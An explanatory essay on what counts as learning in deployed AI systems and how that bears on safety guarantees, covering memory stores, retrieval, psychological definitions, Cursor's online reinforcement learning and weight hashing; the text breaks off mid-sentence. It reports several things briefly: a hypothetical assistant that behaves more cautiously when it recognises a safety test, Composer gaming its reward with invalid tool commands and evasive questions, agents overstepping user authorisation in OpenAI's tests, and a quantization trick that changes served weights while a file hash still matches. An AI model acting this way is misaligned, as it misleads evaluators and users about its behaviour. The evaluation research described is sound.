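# What counts as learning in a deployed AI system: operational definitions for safety guarantees

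## Why a safety guarantee needs a definition of learning

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a claim that the system will stay within stated limits while people use it. For example, a developer might claim that a chatbot will refuse to help build a weapon, or that a clinical assistant will not invent a drug dose. The evidence comes largely from tests run before the system was deployed, so the guarantee also depends on the assumption that nothing relevant to the results has changed since then. People often express this assumption by saying that the deployed system does not learn.

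*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (Oxford AIGI), gives the simplest form of the argument. A government institute receives a model M from its developer, tests it, and reports on what M can do and what risks it carries. The developer then releases M. The report describes the released product only because it is the same M that the institute tested. Oxford AIGI says that developers train, freeze, evaluate and then deploy today's large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and holds that an evaluation stays valid until the developer ships an update. Other branches of AI work similarly. According to *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of learning during use, agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) typically stop learning once deployed, and their operators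 retrain them when performance drops.

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues find the same assumption throughout current evaluation practice. They argue that even post-release monitoring relies on it, because developers calibrate the monitors on the version they tested.

A system that never changes after testing can still fail, because testers can try only a sample of inputs. But if the system does change, the test results describe a different system from the one in use.

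People can agree on every fact about a product and still disagree on whether it learns. Oxford AIGI writes that deployed models learn nothing from their conversations with users, and that when ChatGPT recalls someone's name it is only looking something up. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new memory system, says memory helps ChatGPT learn a user's preferences and describes a background process that learns from many conversations. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* uses the word the same way, telling developers that their agents can now learn from every session through memories stored as files.

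Neither Oxford AIGI nor the companies have their facts wrong, but they mean different things by "learning". Oxford AIGI means changes inside the model, on the practical grounds that an operator can delete a harmful document but no one knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a trained network. The companies mean changes that the user experiences. A hospital that reads "this product does not learn from its users" in a contract therefore cannot tell whether last week's conversations will affect next week's answers.

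### The parts of a deployed system

The model is the trained network, which turns an input into a probability distribution over outputs. For a language model, the outputs are the possible continuations of a text. The model's weights are the numerical parameters, often many billions, that training has set. The context is the text the model receives when it answers, which contains the operator's standing instructions, the user's question and the earlier turns of the conversation. A session is a series of interactions that share one context, and it ends when the software discards that context.

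A model with fixed weights has no memory beyond its context. It can use the first nine messages of a chat when it answers the tenth only because the software supplies them again. Anything that needs to last longer has to be kept outside the context. A store is anything outside the weights that the system can write to and later read, such as memory notes, logs, or skill files (written instructions for a kind of task). A retrieval index is a searchable collection of documents. When a question comes in, the software searches the index for matching passages and copies them into the context, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The contents of stores and indexes usually reach the model through the context, so a model can start to give different answers without any change to its weights.

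The system is the model together with its prompts, memory, retrieval index, tools and serving software. Its persistent state is everything in it that remains after a session ends and can affect a later one. Its experience is the inputs and feedback it has received and the outputs it has produced since its assessment.

Engineers use "frozen" to describe a system's weights, but readers can easily take it to describe the whole system. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) measured how much a system can change while its weights stay fixed. They work for The Memory Company, whose memory software the experiment uses, though they have released their data and test code. They gave an AI agent 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank, four times each. A baseline agent could search about 700 policy documents but kept nothing between attempts. Other agents could also write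 a short rule into a store after each attempt and search the store on the next. The store began empty, and the weights stayed the same throughout.

With Mistral Large, an open-weight model, the baseline's success rate stayed flat from the first attempt to the fourth. An agent that was told only whether it had succeeded or failed reached 1.6 times the baseline's overall rate. One that also saw the correct sequence of actions after each failure reached 2.6 times, and solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the baseline never solved. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, rose from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections. Because the tasks were repeated, the corrections partly gave the agent the answers in advance, so these figures are weak evidence of how it would do on new tasks. That limitation hardly matters for the premise of a guarantee, because an assessor who tested the first attempt and read "frozen weights"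 on the data sheet would still have been wrong about the fourth.

Tablan and colleagues then also froze the stores and gave each model read-only access to the store the other had filled. Mistral Large gained 22.4 percentage points over its own baseline, and Claude Sonnet 5 gained 6.6. At least part of what each model had picked up was therefore in its store and could be transferred with it. The word "frozen" is thus safe to use only when the frozen component is named, as in "frozen weights", "frozen store" or "frozen index".

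Developers sometimes retest a model when they deploy it inside a new system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, has an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI repeated some of its tests with the model inside the new system or under longer time budgets, and many of the results were similar. It also wrote new tests, including one in which an agent worked through a chain of tasks in a single persistent environment. OpenAI flagged 8.6% of runs for moderately overstepping what the user had authorised when five tasks lay between the first and the last, and 19.7% when ten did. No run showed a severe breach. Tests of the model on single tasks could not have measured these rates. The rise does not prove that earlier tasks changed how the agent handled later ones, because a longer chain also gives the agent more chances to overstep.

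### What makes a definition operational

An operational definition specifies a procedure that settles whether a claim is true. The claim "The assistant does not learn in any significant way" specifies no such procedure. A testable claim would be "The file of weights on the server today is identical to the file that the assessors tested", because someone can compare the two files.

Operational definitions go back to Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him. Every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to devise new ways to measure them. In 1927 he proposed that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations by which people measure it. His main example was length. People measure a table with a ruler, but they can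 measure the distance to the moon by timing a light signal. Bridgman held that different sets of operations define different concepts, which strictly should have different names, though he allowed a single name in practice where both operations apply and give the same result.

Philosophers and psychologists now commonly regard this as an extreme and outdated theory of meaning. A guarantee does not need the theory, because someone can believe that learning is more than any test for it and still insist that a contract specify the test. Bridgman's warning about names is still useful, because comparing weights, comparing stores and comparing answers are different operations, and using one word for all of them does harm as soon as their results differ.

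The procedure must also specify details that look minor. *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studied planning software for self-driving cars that keeps receiving updates after release. It found that the same saved versions could pass or fail depending on evaluation choices that researchers usually leave unstated. One such choice is which version to use as the reference. Over 12 runs of one planner, driving scores had dropped by the time the planner finished training on new material, and they stayed down. Yet backward transfer, a standard measure of forgetting, showed no detectable change. It compares the final version with the version that had just finished each stage of training, and by then the scores had already dropped. An evaluator who used backward transfer to check whether the cars still drove as well as on release day would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

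A definition based on behaviour therefore has to specify at least a probe, a reference and a tolerance. A probe is a fixed test input that the evaluator gives the system at different times or after different experiences. The tolerance is the largest difference in behaviour that does not count as a change under the guarantee.

### States and updates

Pacchiardi and colleagues offer a notation that helps to set rival definitions side by side. Let $z_{s,t}$ stand for the internal state of the system after turn $t$ of session $s$. The state may include earlier inputs and outputs, memories, weights and other settings. When an input $x$ arrives, the system draws its output $y$ from the distribution

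$$p(y \mid z_{s,t}, x),$$

which depends on the state and the input together. An update rule then produces the next state from the old state, the input, the output and any feedback $r_{s,t}$ from the environment, such as a user's correction. With $U$ for the rule, a step within a session looks like this:

$$z_{s,t+1} = U(z_{s,t},\, x_{s,t},\, y_{s,t},\, r_{s,t}).$$

A system is frozen if its state never changes, so that $z_{s,t} = z_{0,0}$ for every session and turn. Its output distribution depends only on $x$ and is the same for every user on every day.

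A constant state $z$ keeps the distribution of answers constant, but individual answers can still vary. A frozen system can give two different replies to the same question, so a single changed answer is weak evidence that $z$ has changed. Unchanged behaviour doesn't show that $z$ is constant either, because a note that no search ever retrieves changes $z$ without affecting any answer.

Whether the same equations describe a system as changing during a conversation also depends on what we put into the state $z$ and what into the input $x$. Take the fifth message of a chat. For the system as Pacchiardi and colleagues describe it, $x$ is that message and $z$ includes the earlier exchange, so the state changes at every turn. For the model alone, $x$ is the whole context, including the earlier messages, and $z$ is only the weights, which have not changed.

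Pacchiardi and colleagues sort systems into four levels by where adaptation takes place. They classify the last three levels as forms of continual learning, the field's term for learning that continues as new experience arrives.

| Level | What changes with experience | How long the change lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No change to last | A model that answers each query separately |
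| In-context | The context | Until the session ends | A chatbot that keeps to an instruction from earlier in the chat |
| Storage-based | An external store | Across sessions | Chatbot memory, skill files |
| Parameter-based | The weights, or the agent's architecture | Across sessions | Methods, still mostly in research, that retrain a model on what it meets in use |

One system can combine several levels of learning, and an operator can run storage-based and parameter-based learning separately for each user or centrally for all users.

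The boundaries between the levels are less clear than they appear in the table. Pacchiardi and colleagues list RAG as an example of storage-based learning, but they classify updating a retrieval index over time as parameter-based. That may fit their broad notion of a parameter, which includes how a system's models connect as well as the weights. But it conflicts with ordinary usage, because adding a document to an index doesn't change any weights.

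They also leave out two changes that can alter the weights: one-off fine-tuning (further training) that a user starts, and the release of a new version by the developer. They are interested in continuous, autonomous change, and neither of these qualifies. This is a reasonable choice for a paper that aims to have evaluators follow a system's behaviour over time instead of testing it once. Someone who relies on a guarantee may need a different definition, because a new version can make last year's test results just as out of date as continuous learning can.

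### A hospital assistant and six changes

Suppose a hospital runs an assistant that answers staff questions from the hospital's own documents. It consists of a language model, a retrieval index of clinical guidelines and local policies, a store for notes, and serving software that assembles each context and puts the current date at the top. In September, a safety team asks the assistant several hundred questions, finds that the answers agree with the guidelines, and approves it for use on the wards. The approval relies on the statement that the assistant does not learn in use. Over the following months, six things happen, and after each one, someone can ask one of the September questions again and get a different answer.

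1. Every night the supplier trains the model further on the answers that staff corrected during the day, so that the weights each morning differ from those of the evening before.
2. A cardiologist asks for doses in a table, without brand names. The assistant saves a note of her preference in its store and follows it in her later sessions.
3. Library staff add newly published guidelines to the retrieval index. The assistant had no part in writing or choosing them.
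4. The serving software adds the assistant's own past answers to the retrieval index, where later searches find them alongside the guidelines.
5. During one long conversation a doctor corrects the assistant's reading of an abbreviation, and the assistant uses the corrected reading from then on. At the end of the conversation the software discards the context, and nothing goes into the store.
6. From 1 January the assistant answers some questions differently from the way it answered them in December. Nobody has touched the weights, the index or the serving software, and the system has stored nothing.

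## How psychology and machine learning have defined learning

Psychologists have argued over the definition of learning since at least the 1930s, because an animal's behaviour can change from one day to the next for many reasons, and only some of them look like learning. Their definitions fall into two main families. Functional definitions treat learning as a change in behaviour that results from experience, while mechanistic definitions treat it as a change inside the organism that results from experience, whether or not its behaviour also changes.

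### Problems in both families

*What is learning?* (De Houwer, Barnes-Holmes and Moors, 2013) reviews the objections to each definition. Anyone who can watch an animal can apply the functional definition, which counts an effect of experience on behaviour as learning. Critics say that it leaves out some learning, because an animal can learn something and show no sign of it until much later. They also say that it includes things that are not learning. A loud bang makes a person jump, for example, but few people would call the jump learning. De Houwer and colleagues concede this example, but they think the critics overstate how much the definition wrongly includes, because a change that comes from an animal's genes is not a result of experience and so never counted.

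Many textbook authors responded by defining learning as a change inside the organism. The psychologist Michael Domjan, for example, defines it as an enduring change in the mechanisms of behaviour. This accounts for delayed effects, since something in the animal must have lasted from the experience to the behaviour. But nobody knows exactly what changes in a brain when an animal learns, or how to detect it. Researchers therefore still infer learning from behaviour, even though by their own definition an animal can learn without behaving differently, and its behaviour can change for other reasons.

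De Houwer and colleagues give an example of the damage done by equating learning with one mechanism. In classical conditioning, a dog comes to salivate at a light that has regularly preceded food. Until the early 1970s, many researchers equated conditioning with one supposed mechanism, the unconscious forming of links between stimulus and response. Experiments then found little sign of conditioning in people who were unaware of how the events were related. In 1974 the psychologist William Brewer concluded that there was no convincing evidence of conditioning in adult humans, and many psychologists lost interest in the subject. But the experiments had discredited only the mechanism, and people's responses still changed when two events regularly occurred together. A developer who equates learning with changes to the weights could similarly conclude that the simulated bank agents Tablan and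 colleagues tested had not learned, even though their success rates rose while their weights stayed fixed.

The objection that nobody can detect the internal change is much weaker for software, where an operator can compare saved files. But the operator cannot tell from a list of changed files how the system will now behave.

### Regularities in the environment

De Houwer and colleagues propose a narrower functional definition, in which learning is a change in an organism's behaviour caused by regularities in its environment. They compare learning with evolution, since an individual adapts to its environment within its lifetime much as a species does over generations.

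They define behaviour as any observable response, including salivation and electrical activity in the brain, but not the organism's physical makeup. In an AI system, the numbers a network computes while it answers would therefore count as behaviour if someone records them, but the weights would not. The change in behaviour also need not be for the better, so a habit that harms the animal is still learned.

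A regularity is anything more than one stimulus at one moment. It can be the same stimulus repeated, two stimuli together on a single occasion, or an action and its consequence, as when an animal presses a lever and food arrives. A single loud bang is not a regularity, so the jump it causes no longer counts as learning.

The requirement of a regularity is harder to apply when language is involved. If an experimenter tells someone that a shock will follow a light, the person may come to fear the light without ever experiencing the two together. Some researchers had attributed this to the pairing of the words "light" and "shock". De Houwer and colleagues reply that the sentence "a light will not be followed by a shock" contains the same pair but has a very different effect. In their view, the instruction works only because the listener acquired language through a long history of other experiences.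 A language model fits that description well. Training has already equipped it to use sentences, so one sentence from a user can change its later answers. But almost any sentence presents several stimuli at once, so the requirement of a regularity excludes very little in a system that runs on text.

The causal link between experience and a change in behavior is a hypothesis that needs experimental support. Newborns close their hands when something touches the palm, but this reflex later disappears. This counts as learning only if it results from repeated touching rather than from brain development on a genetic schedule. In principle, a researcher could find out by varying how often babies' palms are touched and keeping everything else the same. For the dog that salivates at a light, the control is a dog that gets the same number of lights and the same amount of food, but never together. De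 Houwer and colleagues warn that such control is difficult or impossible outside the laboratory. Software is an exception, because an operator can copy a system, give the copies different experiences and then test them with the same probes.

### Maturation, fatigue and the length of the day

The grip reflex may be a case of maturation, one of several causes of changed behaviour that psychologists have distinguished from learning. *Embracing multiple definitions of learning* (Barron, Hebets and colleagues, 2015) collected definitions from psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and machine learning, and several of these definitions list exclusions. In 1951 the zoologist William Thorpe ruled out fatigue, sensory adaptation, maturation and injury. In 1979 the psychologist Paul Chance also ruled out reflexes, instincts, disease and drugs.

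Each exclusion has its own reason. Maturation would have happened whatever the animal's particular experiences. Fatigue results from what the animal has done, but it passes with rest and leaves the animal no better informed. Motivation affects whether an animal uses what it knows. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may ignore the lever after a large meal. Barron and colleagues add the example of a person who sprains an ankle and walks more slowly afterwards. The injury caused the change, which may last for weeks, but the person has not learned to walk slowly.

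Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, object that a list of exclusions is almost certain to be incomplete. They propose instead that learning must rest on information the system has processed from its environment. This requirement excludes genetically programmed maturation without having to list it, while a visual system that needs light and images to develop properly still counts as learning from them.

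Behaviour that depends on day length is the closest natural counterpart to the hospital's sixth case, in which the assistant's answers change on 1 January. Many birds come into breeding condition as the days lengthen in spring, and a keeper can bring this on in midwinter by leaving the lamps on for longer. The bird behaves differently in April and December because the light differs, and biologists attribute this to an inherited response rather than learning. Similarly, the assistant's answers change because the date at the top of its context has changed, and they would change back if someone reset the clock to December.

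Read literally, the definition that De Houwer and colleagues gave in 2013 counts birds' breeding in spring as learning, because several weeks of long days are a regularity (one stimulus at many moments) and they change the birds' behaviour. The wording in *Learning in Individual Organisms, Genes, Machines, and Groups* (De Houwer and Hughes, 2022) helps exclude this case because it concerns changes in how a system behaves towards a given stimulus. A bird that responds to fourteen hours of light in the same way every spring has not changed in that sense.

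The parallel is imperfect, though, because a bird can carry something over from earlier weeks, while the assistant in the sixth case carries nothing over. In many species, a bird that has been through a long summer stops responding to long days, so the same day length affects it differently in spring and late summer.

### Rats that learned without showing it

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published the standard demonstration that an animal can learn without showing it. *Introduction and removal of reward, and maze performance in rats* (the title given in Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction*) compared three groups of hungry rats that each ran a maze once a day. The always-rewarded group found food in the goal box every time, the never-rewarded group found none, and the late-rewarded group found food only from day 11 onwards.

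The always-rewarded rats made steadily fewer errors, while the late-rewarded rats improved little in the first ten days. The late-rewarded rats found food on day 11, and on day 12, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, they performed as well as the always-rewarded rats. A single meal cannot explain this, because the always-rewarded rats had also had one meal by day 2 and still needed many more days to reach the same level. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the late-rewarded rats had learned the layout during the ten days without food but did not use it until they had a reason to, which psychologists call latent learning.

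Even the rats that were never rewarded improved slightly over 17 days, according to Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a caption from another textbook. The experiment is therefore evidence that an animal can learn much more than its behaviour shows, but weaker evidence that learning can leave behaviour completely unchanged.

This understatement is serious for anyone who has to give a guarantee. An assessor who tested the late-rewarded rats on day 10 would have badly misjudged how they would run on day 12. The same can happen in the hospital's second case, where the assistant saves a note of the cardiologist's preference. A safety team that repeats the September questions from its own account gets the September answers, because the new behaviour appears only when the cardiologist logs in. A set of probes can reveal such learning only if it happens to include the condition that brings out the changed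 behaviour, as the food did for the rats.

De Houwer and colleagues do not think that latent learning refutes functional definitions. A cause in their sense can act after a delay and only under certain conditions, so the rats' performance on day 12 can depend on days 1 to 10 even though little happened in between. They accept, however, that nobody can say learning has taken place until behaviour has changed at least once. Researchers can wait for that change, but for a guarantee it comes too late, since the changed behaviour may be what the guarantee was supposed to rule out.

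Lövdén and colleagues avoid the problem by defining learning as a change in what a system could do, regardless of what it has done so far. They acknowledge that potential behaviour is vague and leave each field to work out how to measure it.

### Definitions that require improvement

Computer scientists have often required that the change be an improvement, a condition that De Houwer and colleagues reject. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, defined learning in 1983 as adaptive changes that let a system do the same task, or similar tasks, more efficiently and effectively the next time (quoted in Doyle 1988, *On Rationality and Learning*). Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) gives the definition that most students of the field now meet. A program learns from experience $E$, with respect to a class of tasks $T$ and a performance measure $P$, if its performance at $T$,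 as measured by $P$, improves with $E$.

If $P_T(z)$ is the score on those tasks of a system in state $z$, Mitchell's condition is that experience takes the system from one state to another with

$$P_T(z_{\text{after}}) > P_T(z_{\text{before}}).$$

This suits engineering. An engineer picks the task and the measure, and a training method that changes a program without improving it has failed. A guarantee needs a different condition. Let $Q(z)$ be a measure of whatever the guarantee covers, such as the share of answers that give a wrong dose, and let $\varepsilon$ be the tolerance. The guarantee holds as long as

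$$|Q(z_{\text{after}}) - Q(z_{\text{before}})| \le \varepsilon.$$

A system can meet either condition without meeting the other. Suppose the nightly training in the hospital's first case makes the assistant steadily worse at doses. The assistant has not learned with respect to doses in Mitchell's sense, and the supplier could truthfully say so even though its weights change every night. If the training instead makes the assistant better at matching the style of the staff's corrections but worse at doses, it has learned with respect to style, and a supplier who measures only style would report an improvement.

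Scott (1983) reports in *Learning* that Arthur Samuel's checkers program, one of the earliest programs to learn a game, got worse at beating strong opponents when it went on learning in games against weak ones. Under Simon's definition, the same series of changes was learning with respect to some games of checkers and not others. Riddle (1999) wrote "Choice of P very important!!" in course notes on Mitchell's definition, where P is the performance measure. Doyle uses the example of Penelope, who slowed her weaving to hold off her suitors, to argue that whether faster work is better depends on the worker's aims.

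Definitions that require improvement also cover many kinds of change. Scott remarks that he shaves better after changing his razor blade, and that Simon's definition would count each new blade as learning. Riddle gives the example of a database that answers queries better because its users update its entries, and so meets Mitchell's definition.

Scott's other objection to defining learning as improvement is that people learn many things that improve nothing. When he tells his readers that he was born on a Tuesday, they learn it, though it is hard to imagine how they could use it. Knowledge can also become useful later, as when a visitor notices the public library in a strange town and has no use for knowing where it is until somebody asks the way. Scott therefore drops improvement and defines learning as any process in which a system builds a representation of its past interactions with its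 environment that it can later retrieve and interpret.

Doyle thinks that definitions of this kind are badly mistaken, because most experiences are not worth recording. Memorising the shape of the 20,000th leaf one sees wastes memory, and Doyle would not call it learning. This is a fair point about designing an efficient machine, but it does not help a hospital, because a note that was not worth saving can still turn up in a later search and change an answer.

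### Machines, and the case for several definitions

De Houwer and Hughes wanted a definition that would also work for genes, machines and groups, so they left out any claim about mechanism. In the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*, De Houwer explains that different systems probably store information in different ways, so a definition based on storage makes them hard to compare. He gives the example of a school of fish that learns as a group even though some of its members do not. The fish at the front learn to avoid a shipwreck after repeatedly finding sharks there, while the fish at the back avoid it only because they follow the fish ahead.

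The broader definition still excludes some changes in behaviour. De Houwer stresses that a system has learned only if it responds differently to a stimulus because of regularities it has met, so a change in behaviour in response to its environment is not enough. De Houwer and Hughes also distinguish learning from damage to a system and from programming it. In software, programming is hard to distinguish from experience. When the hospital's library staff add a guideline to the index, for example, they could be programming the system or giving it something to read.

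Lövdén and colleagues argue that De Houwer and Hughes have defined learned behaviour, which is the product of learning, whereas most people use "learning" to mean the internal process. Their own proposal combines the two families of definition. They define learning as a system's processing of information from its environment, which changes the system's properties and thereby alters both its potential behaviour and its reactions to that information. The last condition excludes direct effects. An animal has not learned anything just because a hormone acts on it, but if it reacts differently to the same hormone the next time, most people would call that reaction learned.

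Barron and colleagues doubt that any single definition of learning can serve every purpose. They compare "learning" with "gene" and "fitness", which biologists also define in more than one way. A researcher who models evolution needs to know how behaviour changes and can ignore the nervous system, while a neuroscientist may need to identify a particular change in the nervous system. Barron and colleagues advise researchers to keep the various definitions, relate them to a shared idea (an orderly updating of a system's properties as it processes new information), and state in each study which one they are using. Lövdén and colleagues are more concerned about the problems caused by having so many definitions, but they too expect each field to work out its own version of a shared definition, so the two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. De Houwer and colleagues disagree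 more with both groups, since they would reserve the word "learning" for effects on behaviour.

For safety guarantees, the pluralists have the better case, because a hospital worried about changed answers and a regulator that wants to compare files need different tests. But pluralism works only if people state which definition they are using. If a contract doesn't define learning, the supplier can wait until something has gone wrong and then choose a definition under which it kept its promise.

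### Verdicts on the six hospital cases

The table applies five definitions to the hospital assistant, taking the whole assistant as the system.

| Case | Any effect of experience on behaviour | Effect of regularities on behaviour | Enduring internal change from experience | Improvement with experience | Umbrella definition of Lövdén and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nightly training on corrections | Yes | Yes | Yes | If scores rise | Yes |
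| 2. Saved note of a preference | Yes | Yes | Yes | If scores rise | Yes |
| 3. Staff add new guidelines | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | If scores rise | Probably |
| 4. Own answers enter the index | Yes | Yes | Yes | If scores rise | Yes |
| 5. Correction within one conversation | Yes | Yes | No | If scores rise | Yes |
| 6. New date | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The sixth case counts as learning only under the simple functional definition, for the same reason that the loud bang does. It does not count under the definition based on regularities because the date line resembles what psychologists call a prime, a single stimulus that affects the response to the next one, and De Houwer and colleagues distinguish priming from conditioning. Under the umbrella definition, the assistant has not learned because it would react to the same date in the same way again.

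In the fourth case, the assistant's earlier answers are part of its environment, just as a rat's lever presses are part of the rat's environment. If one of those answers was wrong and the assistant now repeats the error, the change still qualifies as learning under every definition in the table except improvement.

Whether the assistant learned from the new guidelines depends on whether an edit by the library staff counts as part of its experience. De Houwer and Hughes would probably treat the edit as programming. Riddle counts users' updates to a database as experience, so Riddle's only question would be whether the answers improved. The change probably meets the umbrella definition, because the indexing software processed information from outside the system and the assistant reacts differently as a result.

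The correction of the abbreviation fails only the requirement that the change be enduring, because the software discards it along with the context. But if the doctor kept the same conversation open for a month, the assistant would use the corrected reading throughout. Whether that would count as enduring is unclear, because Domjan's definition sets no minimum time.

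## Learning as a change in the model's weights

The simplest definition considers only the model's weights. A deployed system has learned, on this definition, if the weights that produce its answers differ from the weights that the assessors tested. With $w_0$ for the tested weights and $w_t$ for the weights in use at time $t$, the condition is

$$w_t \neq w_0.$$

Everything else can change without counting as learning, including the prompts, the notes in a store and the documents in a retrieval index.

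Many people who use this definition also assume that the weights changed because of what the system encountered in use. Oxford AIGI separates learning during deployment from updates that a developer trains, evaluates and then releases. But nobody can tell why two sets of weights differ from the weights alone. A night of training on users' corrections, a new version built from paid annotators' work and a faulty disk all give $w_t \neq w_0$. Telling them apart requires records of the training, and Oxford AIGI suggests that regulators require developers to keep such logs. The cause usually doesn't matter for a guarantee based on test results.

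One reason to single out the weights is that they store the results of safety training. Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by adjusting the same numbers that hold its knowledge of chemistry or Python, and Oxford AIGI points out that nothing protects the refusals from changes to that knowledge. Neural networks also tend to overwrite old knowledge when they learn something new, which is called catastrophic forgetting. An update that teaches a model about a new software library could therefore unintentionally weaken its refusals.

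Oxford AIGI illustrates this with CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. When CodeBot refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are. If training rewards CodeBot for satisfying users, it gradually refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it. It might also learn to recognise the formal style of a safety test and answer more cautiously in tests than elsewhere, in which case a retest would miss the problem. These are thought experiments, but each step is an ordinary effect of training on feedback.

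The other half of the case is Oxford AIGI's contrast between deleting a document and removing a learned pattern. The contrast holds for a single pattern, since it is hard to remove one thing from six months of learning and keep the rest. But it overstates the difficulty of returning to an earlier version of the model, because an operator who has kept the assessed weights can reload them and remove everything the model has learned since.

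### A coding assistant that changed several times a day

At least one company has run a product that works much like CodeBot. Cursor is a code editor whose Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trained the model on programmers' responses to these suggestions. Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day, and the company sent new versions of it to users throughout the day.

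The method was reinforcement learning. In a simplified version that Jain gives, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, while showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

Training therefore pushes the model to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The resulting version made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

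The calculation behind each update is valid only for suggestions that the current version has made, so Cursor had to deploy the new weights after every update before it could collect data for the next one. Each cycle took between one and a half and two hours, after which a safety certificate for the previous weights would have been out of date. Developers of such a product cannot follow the usual order of training, freezing the weights, evaluating and deploying, because deployment is a step in the training.

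Tab only suggests edits, so the harm it could do was limited. By March 2026 Cursor was applying the same approach to Composer, a model that carries out programming tasks by reading files and running commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company could release new weights as often as every five hours, and that it tested each new version for serious regressions before release. A developer can therefore change a model's weights often and still evaluate every version, as long as the tests cover whatever the guarantee is about and take no more than a few hours.

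Training on real users also taught Composer unwanted habits. Because the engineers discarded examples containing an invalid tool command, Composer learned to issue such commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. The engineers noticed the fall in edits through monitoring and changed the reward. These faults are much milder than an erosion of refusals, but they arose in the way Oxford AIGI imagines for CodeBot. The repair also fits Oxford AIGI's argument, since the engineers corrected the rewards and trained further rather than finding the habits in the weights and removing them.

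It is unclear whether Tab still changes this often. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build on 30 November. According to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), the renamed product keeps many of the old features, but the article does not cover how the company now trains its models.

A customer could also misread the company's privacy terms as a guarantee that the model's weights stay the same. Under Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may train on a customer's code, prompts and editing actions only if the customer has turned Privacy Mode off. This setting controls whose data can change the weights, so a customer with Privacy Mode on presumably still gets a model that other people's data has changed.

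Products like Tab were rare when Cursor described it. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) cites Tab's daily updates as one way to work around the limits of fixed models, but adds that no lab had yet released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use.

### Comparing hashes

The weight definition has an unusually clean test, which is to compare cryptographic hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 64-character string. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that share a string. The assessors hash the weights they have tested and print the result in their report. Later, someone with access to the weights in use hashes those and compares the two strings. The developer does not have to publish the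 weights, and nobody has to choose probes or agree on a tolerance.

The difficulty lies in deciding what to hash. For a matching string to mean that the weights are the same, the comparison has to cover:

- Every trained number in the released file, including those that the format stores apart from the rest. Many releases use compressed weights, and as Liu, Lu and colleagues note in *In-Cell Learning* (2026), training only the parameters of the normalisation layers (small layers that rescale signals inside the network) leaves the compressed weights untouched.
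- Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that an operator trains and uses alongside a large model. A common kind adds the product of two thin matrices to one of the model's own matrices. The original file stays identical to the last bit, while the model answers differently.
- The weights as served, meaning the numbers in the server's memory at the moment the model answers. Software can load an approved file and then alter what it has loaded.
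- Every copy in use. Cursor tested versions of Composer against each other on live traffic, so two users could have had different weights at the same time. Wilf-Townsend expects that if models come to adapt to individual users, there will be at least as many models as users, and each would need its own comparison.

A hash can also raise a false alarm. Converting a file to another number format changes its hash even though nobody has trained the model, so the assessors should record a hash for each format they approve. A customer who reaches the model over the internet cannot compute the hash, because the weights are on the supplier's machines. The supplier can report a matching hash, but the customer then has to trust the supplier unless an auditor or tamper-resistant hardware computed it.

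Under this test, only the nightly training counts as learning in the hospital assistant. The hash stays the same when the assistant saves the cardiologist's preference, when its own answers enter the index, when a doctor corrects it in conversation and when the date changes. It also stays the same when library staff add guidelines, so nobody has to decide whether their edits count as the assistant's experience. These results will satisfy someone who regards an external store as a mere memo, but the safety team has less reason to be satisfied, since all six changes can alter the answers the team approved.

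A match shows that the weights are unchanged, but a mismatch doesn't show the size of the change, because a rounding difference in one weight and a complete retraining both produce one. An operator who expects small updates needs some measure of how much the model has changed, such as the drift bounds that Oxford AIGI proposes. Oxford AIGI also hopes that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, will help. If researchers could identify, say, the 50 internal features that implement refusal, an operator could check after each update whether those features had survived. Oxford AIGI concedes that nobody has such tools yet, because current methods describe a network that stays the same while people study it.

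### Updates that leave the released file unchanged

Liu and colleagues have built a training method for which the choice between hashing a file and hashing the served weights determines whether the model counts as having learned.

Their method depends on quantization, a common way of making models smaller. A 4-bit release replaces each weight with one of 16 codes. Each code stands for a level, which the software multiplies by a scale shared by a block of neighbouring weights. Many slightly different weights get the same code, so the file no longer shows where each original weight lay within its rounding interval, which Liu and colleagues call a cell.

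Suppose that neighbouring codes in some block stand for 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3. If an operator changes the weight in use from 0.3 to 0.33, the model calculates with a different number, but anyone who rounds that number gets the original code back. Liu and colleagues do this with billions of weights at once. In slightly altered notation, the weights that answer users are

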